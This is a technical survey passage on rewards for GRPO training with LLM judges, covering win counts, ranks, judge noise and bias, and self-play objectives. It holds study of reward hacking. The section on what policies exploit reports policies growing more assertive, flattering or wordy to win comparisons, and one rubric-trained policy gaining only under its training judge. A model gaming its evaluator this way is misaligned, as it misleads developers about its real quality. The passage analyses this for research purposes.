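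These results concern human labels and offline training, but rank rewards have the same limitation because they give every group the same total influence. Standard GRPO also has it, because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores. Scores can give more weight to prompts with large quality differences only if they are used without this division and the judge uses its scale consistently across prompts.

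### Whether win counts preserve margins

Wang and colleagues claim in *RRC* that win counts avoid this loss. They require a reward to have "margin awareness", meaning that differences in reward are proportional to differences in quality. They prove that GRPO computes the right advantages if the reward r equals bq + d, where q is quality, b is positive and d is any constant. The proof is correct, but it doesn't establish that win counts have this form. They support that claim only with the intuition that a much better response will beat more opponents.

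Win counts don't preserve the size of quality differences, even when the judge is perfectly accurate. If replies A, B, C and D have qualities 0.90, 0.89, 0.88 and 0.20, and the judge compares every pair, A wins three matches, B two, C one and D none. The gap of 0.01 between A and B and the gap of 0.68 between C and D both become a difference of one win.

Win counts can carry margins if the judge is uncertain. Suppose it follows the Bradley–Terry model and prefers response i to response j with probability σ((q_i − q_j)/T), where a larger T means more uncertainty. The expected win rate is

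$$\mathbb{E}[w_i] = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\sigma\left(\frac{q_i-q_j}{T}\right)$$

When z is small, σ(z) is close to 1/2 + z/4. If all the gaps are small compared with T, then

$$\mathbb{E}[w_i] \approx \frac{1}{2} + \frac{G}{4T(G-1)}\,(q_i-\bar q)$$

where q̄ is the group's mean quality. This is the straight-line relation that the proof requires. When the gaps are large compared with T, every probability is close to 0 or 1 and the win rates become ranks. The table shows the advantages that GRPO would compute from the expected win rates.

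| T | Chance that the judge prefers A to B | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 99% | 1.34 | 0.45 | −0.44 | −1.35 |
| 0.01 | 73% | 1.15 | 0.52 | −0.12 | −1.55 |
| 0.05 | 55% | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.40 | −1.72 |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.54 | −1.73 |

Expected win rates are averages over many tournaments, but a training step has only one. If the judge reads each pair once and always picks a winner, the win counts are 3, 2, 1 and 0 unless its verdicts form a cycle. With T = 0.05, D loses all its matches, and there is about a 24 percent chance that A, B and C form a cycle, each beating one of the other two. Each then has two wins, and the advantages are 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 and −1.73, close to the correct ones. Otherwise, the policy gets the usual rank advantages with the top three in a fairly random order, so the margin appears only as an average over many steps.

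The refinements in *RRC* remove this information. Repairing cycles turns the verdicts into a complete order, which restores the counts 3, 2, 1 and 0. Majority voting makes close matches look more decisive. At T = 0.05, the judge prefers A to C in 60 percent of single readings, but A wins 73 percent of majority votes over nine readings. Rewarding each response with its share of the votes would preserve the margin with the same number of calls.

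Even the share of votes a response wins measures how easily the judge can tell it from the other response, which may differ from how much better it is. Whitfill and Slocum give the example of an obvious spelling mistake and a piece of dangerous medical advice. Evaluators would reject a response with either fault almost every time, so the Bradley–Terry model would treat the two faults as equally serious. A judge that reasons before choosing also leaves little uncertainty to measure. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that the standard deviation of GPT-4o's verdict distribution fell from 0.065 to 0.002, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the model explained its choice between two responses before making it.

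Anchors can preserve margins even when the judge's verdicts carry no uncertainty. With an accurate judge, the difference between two responses' win counts is the number of anchors whose quality lies between theirs. If eight anchors have qualities spaced evenly from 0.15 to 0.85, then A, B and C beat all eight and D beats one. GRPO turns those counts into advantages of 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 and −1.73. The claim of margin awareness is therefore more plausible for *RRC*'s anchors than for its round robin, as long as the anchors cover the right range.

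### From Absolute to Relative

Niu, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Absolute to Relative* for discarding the size of quality differences. They say that Bradley–Terry training always rewards a wider gap between the preferred and rejected responses, so reward models can produce extreme scores. One such score can shift a group's mean and distort the advantages of the other responses. Ranks between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 0.25, which they present as a guarantee of stability.

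The guarantee adds little to standard GRPO, which already limits the size of any advantage to 2.65 in a group of eight, however extreme the score. But an extreme score still pushes the other seven advantages closer together, and ranking prevents that. This helps if the score is a mistake and hurts if the response really is terrible, as in the example with reply D. The scores alone are not enough to distinguish the two cases.

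Their method, Reinforcement Learning with Relative Rewards (RLRR), has two forms. For tasks without checkable answers, the Pure Relative Reward is the evenly spaced reward from 1 to 0. For mathematics and logic, the Hybrid Relative Reward adds a bonus to the usual reward for a correct answer:

$$r_i = s_i + \tau\tanh\left(\frac{k_{\max}}{k_i}-1\right)$$

Here s_i is the correctness reward, k_i is the response's place, k_max is the last place and τ is 0.1. With eight responses, first and second place both get a bonus of about 0.100, although Niu and colleagues describe the bonus as a strong boost for the top responses. Fourth place gets 0.076 and last place gets 0.

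If all eight answers are correct, dividing by the standard deviation turns these small bonuses into advantages from 1.12 to −1.58. Niu and colleagues therefore clip the advantages so that correct answers get at least −0.001 and incorrect ones at most 0.001. Before assigning rewards, they sort the answers by correctness and then by length in steps of 2,048 tokens, with correct and shorter answers first.

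The order can come from a conventional reward model's scores or from a Ranking Reward Model, a language model with a classification layer that reads four responses together and predicts their order. Its training data puts correct answers above incorrect ones and orders the rest by a conventional model's scores. If those scores put an incorrect answer above a correct one, a stronger language model supplies the order instead.

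For a group of eight responses, the Ranking Reward Model ranks two sets of four separately. It never compares the top responses from the two sets, so a response's rank depends partly on which set it is in.

For writing, Niu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended prompts and evaluated it on WritingBench, where a separate model scores each text.

| Reward | Overall | Literature and arts |
|---|---|---|
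| Fine-tuning only | 70.9 | 65.8 |
| Skywork reward model, scores | 72.9 | 69.7 |
| Skywork reward model, ranks | 73.6 | 69.8 |
| URM reward model, scores | 73.1 | 69.1 |
| URM reward model, ranks | 74.7 | 70.9 |
| Ranking Reward Model | 81.3 | 75.9 |

Converting the same scores to ranks raised the overall result by 0.8 and 1.6 points, a modest gain like the one in *GOPO*. The Ranking Reward Model added a further 6.6 points, but it differs from the other two both in its training data and in evaluating responses together. Niu and colleagues do not report a model trained on that same data to score responses one at a time, which would separate these effects.

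On reasoning tasks, both forms of RLRR beat GRPO. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Policy | Task | GRPO | Hybrid reward | Pure reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | mathematics | 53.4 | 55.4 | 55.5 |
| | logic | 12.5 | 24.8 | 18.8 |
| 8 billion parameters | mathematics | 62.9 | 65.9 | 64.1 |
| | logic | 54.3 | 64.8 | 61.9 |

Part of the explanation is that RLRR learns from groups in which every answer is correct or every answer is wrong. GRPO gets no signal from these groups, which made up more than 60 percent of its groups late in training. But the order within them seems to matter little. On four mathematics benchmarks, GRPO averaged 36.3 percent and RLRR 38.0 percent. When Niu and colleagues ranked correct answers above wrong ones but shuffled the order among answers with the same correctness, the average was 37.5 percent, which is about 70 percent of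 the gain.

The clipping probably makes these random rankings harmless, because it lets the update reinforce some correct answers without penalising the others. Writing tasks have no correctness label to provide that protection. The advantage over GRPO also depended on group size. On eight mathematics benchmarks, it was 0.4 points with groups of four and 1.0 with groups of eight, but disappeared with groups of 16.

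### Keeping some of the margin

The simplest remedy is to let the judge declare a tie. If it finds A, B and C equally good and better than D, and each tie counts as half a win, the first three each have a win rate of 2/3, and the advantages are 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 and −1.73. If it finds all four replies equal, the policy gets no signal, as it should. But a cautious judge may call too many ties and discard small differences it could have detected.

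Some responses are hard to compare even though they are not equal, such as a witty reply and one that explains the mark. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, leave such pairs unordered. Their training objective raises the total probability of all complete rankings that agree with the known comparisons. If the judge knew only that D is worse than A, B and C, six rankings would agree with that, and training would not favour any one of them. They developed the method for code and instruction following, where programs check several requirements, but a judge could supply the comparisons instead.

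Joint numeric scores, as in Comparative Policy Optimization, can show a large gap directly. A developer can also blend scores with ranks to limit the influence of either. In the example with one terrible reply, averaging the rank rewards with the true qualities gives advantages of 1.07, 0.53, −0.01 and −1.60, so C is now barely penalised. The weights need to be chosen carefully because ranks and scores can differ greatly in spread. Rank rewards in a group of four have a standard deviation of 0.37, while a judge's scores for similar replies may have one of 0.03, in which case the ranks would almost entirely determine a plain average.

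Training can also skip groups without clear differences. DAPO's filter removes only groups whose rewards are all equal, so it never removes a strict ranking. To find these groups, the judge would have to rank each group again with the responses in a different order, and the developer could drop groups whose two rankings disagree too much. This would catch arbitrary orderings but not consistent biases, because a judge that always prefers the longer of two equally good replies would produce the same ranking both times.

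## Whether comparative judgements are more reliable than scores

Advocates of group-wise scoring assume, from research on people, that a judge orders responses more reliably than it scores them. That research supports the assumption only if comparing is sufficiently less noisy than scoring. However, studies of language-model judges have also found that comparing two responses can make some errors more frequent, namely those caused by a consistent preference for traits such as a confident tone.

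### When comparing beats scoring

People's comparisons can be more accurate than their scores if they compare two items in some more direct way than scoring each and checking which score is higher. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, found that this possibility undermines the argument that scores contain more information because they can be turned into an ordering but not recovered from one.

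The researchers ran seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small jobs for pay. They randomly assigned the 100 participants in each experiment either to give every item a number or to pick the larger item in each pair. They then turned the numbers into orderings and counted the errors. Taglines and image relevance have no correct answers, so the table instead gives the rate at which participants disagreed.

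| Task | Errors when comparing (%) | Errors when scoring (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Distances between cities | 17 | 46 |
| Areas of circles | 6 | 18 |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20 | 31 |
| Number of misspelled words | 40 | 46 |
| Relevance of images to a search | 22 | 27 |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13 | 17 |
| Quality of product taglines | 29 | 31 |

Comparing produced fewer errors than scoring in every task. The gap was large for distances between cities, probably because it is easier to tell which of two trips is longer than to guess the mileage of either. It was smallest for taglines, which participants judged on originality, clarity and relevance. Of the seven tasks, this one is the closest to creative writing.

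For three of the tasks, Shah and colleagues also estimated the true quantities from the answers of five people at a time. The squared error for the city distances was 0.168 from comparisons and 0.330 from scores. For the misspellings, it was 0.358 from comparisons and 0.350 from scores, although the comparisons ordered the items better. Comparisons can therefore improve the order of the items without improving the estimate of how far apart they are.

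The theory behind these estimates goes back to L. L. Thurstone's 1927 law of comparative judgement. In its simplest form, every item has a quality q, and a person who compares items i and j picks i if

$$q_i - q_j + \varepsilon > 0$$

where ε is normally distributed noise with variance σ_o². A person who scores item i instead gives q_i plus noise with variance σ_c². Suppose people make n judgements in total, spread evenly over d items or over all the pairs. Shah and colleagues calculate the average squared error per item for the best estimation method in the worst case:

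$$\text{scores: } \frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{comparisons: between } 0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n} \text{ and } \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n}$$

Comparing is certain to be better than scoring if σ_c² > 5σ_o²/κ², and scoring is certain to be better if σ_c² < 0.0008κσ_o². Here σ_c and σ_o are the noise levels of scores and comparisons, κ = Φ(2B/σ_o)(1 − Φ(2B/σ_o)), and B is the furthest any item's quality can lie from the average. The numbers of items and judgements cancel out, so only the two noise levels and B matter. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) states the condition in the same form.

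These guarantees are too loose to settle practical cases, because almost any real judge falls between them. Since κ is at most 1/4, the guarantee for comparing applies only when the noise variance of scores is at least 80 times that of comparisons, and the guarantee for scoring applies only when it is less than a five-thousandth of that of comparisons.

Thurstone's model gives a sharper condition when the items are nearly equal in quality, as the responses in a GRPO group often are. A comparison yields only a win or a loss. Near a tie, this is worth 2/π, or about 64 percent, of a numerical reading of the difference with the same noise. With equal numbers of judge calls, a round robin of G responses then estimates their relative qualities better than separate scores if

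$$\sigma_o^2 < \frac{2}{\pi}\cdot\frac{G}{G-1}\cdot 2\sigma_c^2$$

The last factor, 2σ_c², is the noise variance of the difference between two separate scores. With eight responses, the noise variance of a comparison has to be below 73 percent of that value. If a judge compared responses by scoring each one internally and subtracting, the variance would be 100 percent of that value, so its comparisons would waste information.

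If the developer counts tokens instead of calls, the limit for eight responses falls to 36 percent, because the judge reads two responses in each comparison and scoring could therefore use about twice as many calls. In the earlier example of a judge whose strictness varies from call to call, reading responses together cut the noise from 0.05 to 0.03, which leaves 36 percent of the variance. Comparing would then be clearly more reliable than scoring for the same number of calls, and about as reliable for the same number of tokens.

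Shah and colleagues recommend measuring the noise in both scores and comparisons on a few items with known answers before choosing between them. *ArenaRL* measures only the noise in scores.

### How steady a judge's comparisons are

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, both small and now old models, repeat comparisons and scores 50 times each. The test used 29 questions, including writing and role-play, each with two good answers. When comparing a pair, a judge departed from its own most common verdict 13.6 percent of the time on average. The median was 4 to 6 percent, but each judge exceeded 20 percent on eight questions. One question reached 56 percent, which was possible because judges could also declare a tie.

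The pairs resembled those in a GRPO group because Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality. Both answers averaged over 9 out of 10 when the judges scored them separately, and the mean gap between them was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Yet for about 30 percent of the questions, the verdict was the same all 50 times. These steady verdicts may reflect a real difference that the scores miss, or the judge may have a fixed preference for something irrelevant, and repeating the comparison can't show which.

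Voting removes random error slowly. The majority verdict from 11 trials matched the verdict from all 50 an average of 95 percent of the time. Eleven votes on each of the 28 pairs in a group of eight would take 308 judge calls. Voting also doesn't help with sensitivity to wording. When Yagubyan rephrased the judge's instructions without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in a quarter of the cases tested.

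Yagubyan also reports a position bias, based on response A winning most of GPT-4o-mini's trials on 21 of the 29 questions. This evidence is hard to interpret without knowing what "A" refers to. The order of presentation was random, so if A is the same text in every trial, the judge may have preferred that text. If A is whichever text came first, a judge with a stable preference would appear to change its verdict half the time. Judging each pair in both orders and recording the verdicts separately would avoid this problem.

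Different judges agree moderately well. Yagubyan's two judges agreed on 76 percent of questions, with a kappa of 0.51. *MindTailor* (2026), a study of emotional-support conversations, compared three judges from different developers. Each pair agreed in 66 to 76 percent of cases, or 82 to 91 percent when neither declared a tie. People in an older study agreed with each other in about 63 percent of cases, or about 81 percent when neither declared a tie. Agreement suggests that a verdict is less random, but judges can also agree because they share a bias.

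Cycles in a judge's preferences are another sign of unreliability. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) found cycles in 10.8 percent of samples with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 judge and 7.6 percent with a 70-billion-parameter one, on a public dataset of general requests. Deciding each comparison by coin toss would produce a cycle among three responses 25 percent of the time.

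A cycle of preferences can be legitimate, since one Sun Wukong reply might beat a second on wit, the second might beat a third on plot, and the third might beat the first on character. A reward based on rank still has to break the cycle. In *RRC*, Wang and colleagues settle the pair with the most lopsided votes first, then the next most lopsided, and discard any verdict that would complete a cycle. Without this step, the trained policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 0.6 points lower with the smaller judge and 1.9 points lower with the larger one, but both differences are small enough to be chance.

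A judge that reads several responses at once can also reverse its ranking of two of them because of a third. Tripathi and colleagues had the same Llama judges rank A, B and C, then replaced C with D and checked whether the order of A and B reversed. When the replaced response came last in the list, the order reversed in 10.5 percent of samples for the smaller judge and 7.1 percent for the larger one. When it came first, the figures were 17.0 and 13.5 percent. These lists had only three responses, but if the effect persists in longer ones, a response's reward in joint scoring depends partly on irrelevant responses in the same list and on where they appear.

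### Biases that comparison can sharpen

The noise model can include a steady bias. Let f_i measure an irrelevant trait in response i, for example how confident it sounds, and let λ be the weight that the judge gives it. The judged difference between two responses is then

$$r_i - r_j = (q_i - q_j) + \lambda\,(f_i - f_j) + \text{noise}$$

Reading the responses together can reduce the noise, but it removes the effect of a trait such as a confident tone only if both responses have that trait equally. If they don't, less noise can make the judge choose the worse response more often. Suppose response A is better than B by 0.02, but B's confident tone adds 0.05 to its assessment. If the judge scores them separately with a noise of 0.05 each, it wrongly puts B first 66 percent of the time. If reading them together cuts the effective noise to 0.03 each, it puts B first 76 percent of the time, and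 a majority of nine such readings does so about 96 percent of the time.

The format can also change λ itself. Tripathi and colleagues tested this by rewriting responses to be more assertive, wordier and more complex, or more flattering, without changing their content. Their judges were two Llama and two Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. For comparisons, each judge read the pair in both orders, so a preference for one position could not explain the results.

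In one test, judges assessed pairs of responses only on whether they followed formatting instructions, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. A program had confirmed that both responses did, so the correct verdict was always a tie. The judges' scores tied in 85 to 93 percent of cases when they scored the responses separately, but they declared a tie in only 2 to 7 percent when they compared them, although the instructions allowed ties. Part of this gap may come from rounding. The scores were probability-weighted averages, which would rarely match exactly, so the count presumably used rounded scores, which hide small differences whether or not they are real.

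A further test shows that the separate scores did reflect differences in quality. Tripathi and colleagues paired a response that followed all three formatting instructions with one that broke some of them. With plain wording, comparisons and separate scores both usually identified the better response. When the faulty response sounded assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, particularly if it broke only one or two instructions, but the accuracy of separate scores hardly changed.

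On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversations, they first recorded which of two responses each judge preferred and then rewrote the other one.

| Change to the losing response | Preference reversed, separate scores (%) | Preference reversed, comparison (%) |
|---|---|---|
| More assertive | 9.0 | 35.5 |
| More wordy and complex | 9.3 | 35.2 |
| More flattering | 9.7 | 34.9 |

These reversals are weaker evidence of error than the formatting test, because a language model did the rewriting and may have improved the text. Style also matters more in fiction. An assertive tone is irrelevant to whether an answer has three paragraphs, but it is part of Sun Wukong's character, so a judge may be right to reward it there. For subjective tasks, the experiments therefore show that style affects comparisons more than it affects scores, but not that this is always a mistake.

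An earlier study, *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024), found that whether comparative judgements or scores work better depends on the material. It used two benchmarks with human verdicts. MT-Bench contains ordinary responses. LLMBar-Adversarial contains 319 pairs in which the worse response looks good but doesn't do what the user asked. The table shows how often each judge agreed with people, in percent.

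| Judge | Adversarial pairs, scores | Adversarial pairs, comparison | Ordinary pairs, scores | Ordinary pairs, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52.4 | 36.1 | 51.6 | 60.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1 | 68.0 | 61.7 | 67.2 |
| GPT-4 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 54.6 | 67.9 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.9 | 52.3 | 69.4 |

Comparative judgements were more accurate than scores on ordinary pairs but less accurate on adversarial ones. GPT-3.5 did worse than guessing when it compared adversarial pairs, which suggests a consistent bias rather than noise. The disadvantage of comparing adversarial pairs shrinks from 16 points with GPT-3.5 to 2 with GPT-4o, so it may be small or absent with current judges.

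Some of the contrast between the benchmarks comes from how Jeong and colleagues computed the scores. On the adversarial pairs, they weighted each possible score by its probability, but on the ordinary pairs they used the single score the judge wrote. Such single scores often tie, and Wang, Zhang and Choi found that weighted scores usually predict preferences better. The advantage of comparison on ordinary pairs is therefore probably somewhat smaller than it appears in the table.

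Jeong and colleagues read the judge's reasoning for 100 incorrect verdicts and found that in 64 of them the judge described the worse response's weaknesses accurately, even though it still preferred that response. One of their examples shows that an error can be hard to tell from a difference in taste. The user wanted a witty headline about a study linking spinach to intelligence. People preferred "Spinach: The New Brain Food, or Just Another Leafy Green?", while the judge chose "Spinach It To Win", which some readers would surely find wittier.

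Their remedy, PREPAIR, has the judge analyse each response on its own before comparing the two. This raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the adversarial pairs from 68.0 to 78.1 percent, as good as separate scoring, but lowered it on ordinary pairs from 67.2 to 64.1 percent. GPT-4o's accuracy changed very little on either. In a round robin, the judge could write one analysis per response and reuse it in every match, so eight responses would need eight extra calls.

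A developer can also use comparisons to train the judge and then have it score responses separately. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) turns each item in a judge's training data into an additional paired example, but the judge still reads one item at a time when scoring. Its macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives every category equal weight, was 2.5 points higher than with training on single items alone. This suggests that comparisons can improve a judge even if it never sees a group of responses during policy training.

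### What policies learn to exploit

A fixed benchmark understates the effect of a judge's bias because its responses do not adapt to the judge, as a policy's do during training. If confident replies win more often than others in the same group, training will make the policy's replies more confident, even without any deliberate attempt to please the judge.

Tripathi and colleagues ranked the models in MT-Bench by Elo rating, then had another model rewrite the answers of the three lowest-ranked ones in an assertive tone. Those models rose sharply in the ranking under pairwise judging, while the changes were smaller under separate scoring. They did not train a policy, but a policy could learn to do the same through reinforcement learning, since it needs only a change of tone.

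Comparative rewards can also keep reinforcing traits such as confidence after scores would have stopped doing so. Once every reply is confident enough to score 10, a sample-wise judge can't reward more confidence, but a judge that has to pick a winner can still favour the most confident reply in the group. Policies trained on comparisons have drifted towards longer replies in this way, as in Comparative Policy Optimization without its penalty and in NVIDIA's early runs for *Nemotron 3 Nano*.

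Sample-wise judges can also be exploited, and the best direct evidence comes from the tournament experiments of Yang and colleagues. Qwen2.5-72B supplied both the rewards and the main benchmark scores. The researchers then used Qwen3-30B, which was not used in training, to grade the policies from the end of the first epoch. Qwen3-30B gave much lower scores, with the untrained policy getting 14.1 instead of 32.1, so each policy's gain over the untrained one is more informative than its raw score.

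| Training reward | Gain according to the training judge | Gain according to the new evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO, one overall score | 3.8 | 14.0 |
| Dr. GRPO, one score per rubric item | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| GRPO, one overall score | 6.5 | 16.3 |
| GRPO, one score per rubric item | 10.7 | 10.1 |
| GDPO, one score per rubric item | 8.5 | 19.4 |
| Round robin | 14.1 | 21.4 |
| Tournaments with groups of four | 10.5 to 17.9 | 24.5 to 28.9 |

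Every gain grew by 7 to 14 points except that of GRPO with rubric items, which shrank slightly. That policy seems to have learned something that only the training judge rewarded. The training judge rated its reports about as readable as those of GRPO with one overall score (41.8 and 41.4), but the new evaluator rated them much less readable (25.1 against 34.3). This may be because the policy covered each rubric item at the expense of the report as a whole, which a judge that scored one item at a time did not penalise.

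The other four sample-wise policies kept their gains as well as the comparative policies did. The experiment therefore shows that one sample-wise reward was exploitable, but it doesn't show that such rewards generally are. It also gives no sign that the tournament policies exploited their judge more than the others did, at least during the first epoch. However, both evaluators come from the Qwen family, so a trait that both favour would look like a real improvement even if it weren't one.

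### Who graded the reported gains

Since a policy can learn a judge's preferences, the meaning of a reported gain depends on who measured it.

| Study | Source of training rewards | Graders of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| *RankBuffer* | Qwen3-30B | the same model |
| Yang and colleagues, tournaments | Qwen2.5-72B | the same model, with Qwen3-30B as a check |
| Wang and colleagues, *RRC* | judges they trained from Llama models | GPT-5 for AlpacaEval 2, and answer keys for mathematics and general knowledge |
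| Ye and colleagues, joint scoring | Qwen2.5-72B | trained scoring models, DeepSeek-R1 and three graduate students |

When the training judge is also the evaluator, a gain shows that the policy has improved by that judge's standards. This is useful for comparing how efficiently two methods use the same judge, which is the main purpose of *RankBuffer*. But the evaluation can't distinguish better writing from a closer match to the judge's preferences, and a method that fits the policy to those preferences more efficiently will score higher even where the judge is wrong.

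The *RankBuffer* results leave this open. Its policy's score on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 31.1 before training to 82.8, and even ordinary GRPO reached 72.7. On WritingBench, it rose only from 62.5 to 67.3. This contrast doesn't prove overfitting, because AlpacaEval 2 counts wins, and a small, consistent improvement can win many comparisons. A second evaluator would show how much of the 52-point rise depends on Qwen3-30B.

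Evaluating with a different language model rules out gains that depend on quirks of the training judge. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5, which comes from a different developer than their Llama-based judges, and corrected the AlpacaEval 2 win rates for length. This makes their evidence stronger than *RankBuffer*'s. However, the correction doesn't cover tone or flattery, which many judges may favour. Wang and colleagues also chose each run's best checkpoint by its results with GPT-4o, so their findings may partly reflect preferences that OpenAI's models share.

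Tests with answer keys don't need a judge. *RRC* includes MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, and MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge. The table shows percentage accuracy for the runs with the 8-billion-parameter judge and no voting.

| Training | MATH-500 | MMLU-Redux |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 38.8 | 55.4 |
| Judge's probability as the reward | 41.2 | 51.4 |
| Round robin | 46.4 | 55.1 |
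| Anchors | 47.8 | 55.4 |

The policies trained on rankings improved at mathematics and kept their general knowledge, while the policy trained on the judge's probability lost some. A persuasive style can't produce these results, so the ranking rewards did not just teach the policies to write in a way the judge favours. The advantage in mathematics was much smaller with the 3-billion-parameter judge, at 0.8 points for the round robin and 1.6 for anchors. More importantly for subjective tasks, accuracy on such tests is weak evidence of whether a reply is funny or a character convincing.

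Only human readers can show that people prefer the new responses. Ye and colleagues used them, as did Jia and colleagues in *Writing-Zero*, but both studies were small for the differences they tried to measure. In Comparative Policy Optimization, only 43 of the comparisons with GRPO produced a winner. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that readers prefer one policy 60 percent of the time, a study needs about 200 decisive comparisons, and for a 55 percent preference it needs about 800. The choice of readers also matters, since trained and general readers favoured different writers in the study of literary excerpts.

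## What a policy trained on relative rewards is optimised for

Developers also need outside evaluators because comparative rewards can't show whether the policy is improving. In a round robin, every match has one winner, so the G responses in a group share G(G − 1)/2 wins. Each response plays G − 1 matches, so the average win rate is

$$\bar w = \frac{1}{G}\cdot\frac{1}{G-1}\cdot\frac{G(G-1)}{2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

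Even when a tie counts as half a win for each side, four replies for Sun Wukong average a reward of one half whether they are all brilliant or all terrible, so the reward curve stays flat throughout training.

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains why, in general, a policy's expected win rate against itself is one half. If each entry of a matrix P is the probability that one possible response beats another, then P plus its transpose is a matrix of ones.

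The reward in a repeated tournament can change slightly, but it is no more informative about quality. When Yang and colleagues run tournaments with pairs, the average rescaled reward is about 0.29 if the same response wins every tournament and tends to be higher if different responses win, so it reflects how consistent the results are. They warn that the reward curve is not a reliable sign of convergence, and they measure progress on a separate benchmark instead.

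A win rate against fixed anchors can rise until the policy beats all of them. Sample-wise scores can rise too, but they may mislead. In *RLMR*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter policy on a writing reward model alone. This policy earned higher training scores than the others they compared, but its accuracy at following checkable instructions fell from 83.4 to 80.4 percent and its responses grew to more than 1,400 tokens on average.

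### When every reply is bad

Suppose all four replies to the Sun Wukong prompt break character and talk like a customer-service assistant. A consistent judge still ranks them, so GRPO gives them the same advantages it would give four excellent replies, from 1.34 for the best to −1.34 for the worst. The update makes the least bad reply more likely, even though a reader would reject it.

Sample-wise scoring has the same fault in the update, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean. Scores of 0.20, 0.18, 0.17 and 0.13 for the bad replies give the same advantages as scores of 0.82, 0.80, 0.79 and 0.75.

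Removing the subtraction would not bring the level back, except as noise. If every response to a prompt gets an extra reward c, the expected effect on the policy gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[c\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = c\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = 0$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1. Reinforcement learning on a single prompt only ever moves probability from some responses to others, so a response can gain only at the expense of the rest.

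Absolute scores let a developer distinguish a group with a mean of 0.17 from one with a mean of 0.79 before updating the policy. The developer can plot these means, discard groups whose best score is below a threshold, or rewrite prompts that the policy never handles well. Win rates within a group don't allow any of this. The usefulness of the thresholds depends on how consistently the judge uses its scale across prompts.

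Reinforcing the least bad reply is also less harmful than it sounds. The four advantages add up to zero, so if all four replies have the same length and open with the same out-of-character greeting, their effects on that greeting cancel, and the update neither strengthens nor weakens it. The update strengthens whatever distinguishes the best reply from the others, which could be a first trace of Sun Wukong's voice or just better grammar.

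A pass-or-fail check avoids this risk because, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes, a group whose answers are all wrong gives no training signal. But ranking bad replies may be the only way to improve a policy that can't yet write a good one.

### Playing against oneself

Although the average reward is constant, training on win rates does have an objective. If π_t is the current policy, the expected win rate of response y is

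$$r_t(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_t}\big[P(y\succ y')\big]$$

where P(y ≻ y′) is the probability that the judge prefers y to y′. The policy therefore learns to beat its own current responses.

*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann et al., 2024) uses this reward in an algorithm called Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO). The paper describes the reward as a reward model that changes with the policy and works like a curriculum, because the opponents are always at the policy's own level.

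GRPO on round-robin win rates is close to this. The mean win rate in a group is always one half, so a response's advantage before dividing by the standard deviation is on average exactly r_t(y) − 1/2. The division then rescales each group differently.

In groups of two, GRPO keeps only the sign of the reward difference, so even separate scores lead to an objective of this kind. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show that if there are no ties, its reward part becomes

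$$2\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta,\;y'\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\big[P(y\succ y')\big] - 1$$

where π_old is the policy that sampled the group. Up to constants, this is the payoff in a game between two policies.

### Preferences that form a cycle

A policy can keep beating its earlier versions without making progress. This can happen, for example, if Sun Wukong's reply can be witty, tender or threatening, and three equally large groups of readers rank these styles differently.

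| Readers | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | witty | tender | threatening |
| One third | tender | threatening | witty |
| One third | threatening | witty | tender |

Suppose two-thirds of readers prefer witty responses to tender ones, two-thirds prefer tender to threatening, and two-thirds prefer threatening to witty. A policy could then switch from witty to threatening, then to tender, and then back to witty, with each version beating the one before it by two to one.

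No single score can describe these preferences, because witty would have to score higher than tender, tender higher than threatening, and threatening higher than witty. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to all three pairs gives the styles equal scores and predicts an even split for every pair, although the real splits are 67 to 33.

Win-rate rewards don't assume that such a score exists, but they depend on the mix of styles in the policy's output. If half the replies are witty and the rest are split evenly between tender and threatening, the expected win rates are 0.50 for witty, 0.46 for tender and 0.54 for threatening. Training then favours threatening replies because they beat the most common style. Once threatening replies are common, tender ones do best.

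Game theory offers a stable alternative. A minimax winner is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi\succ\pi')$$

Here P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a response from π beats one from π′. In the example, the minimax winner uses each style a third of the time. Against this mixture, any style wins with probability (1/2 + 2/3 + 1/3)/3, which is one half.

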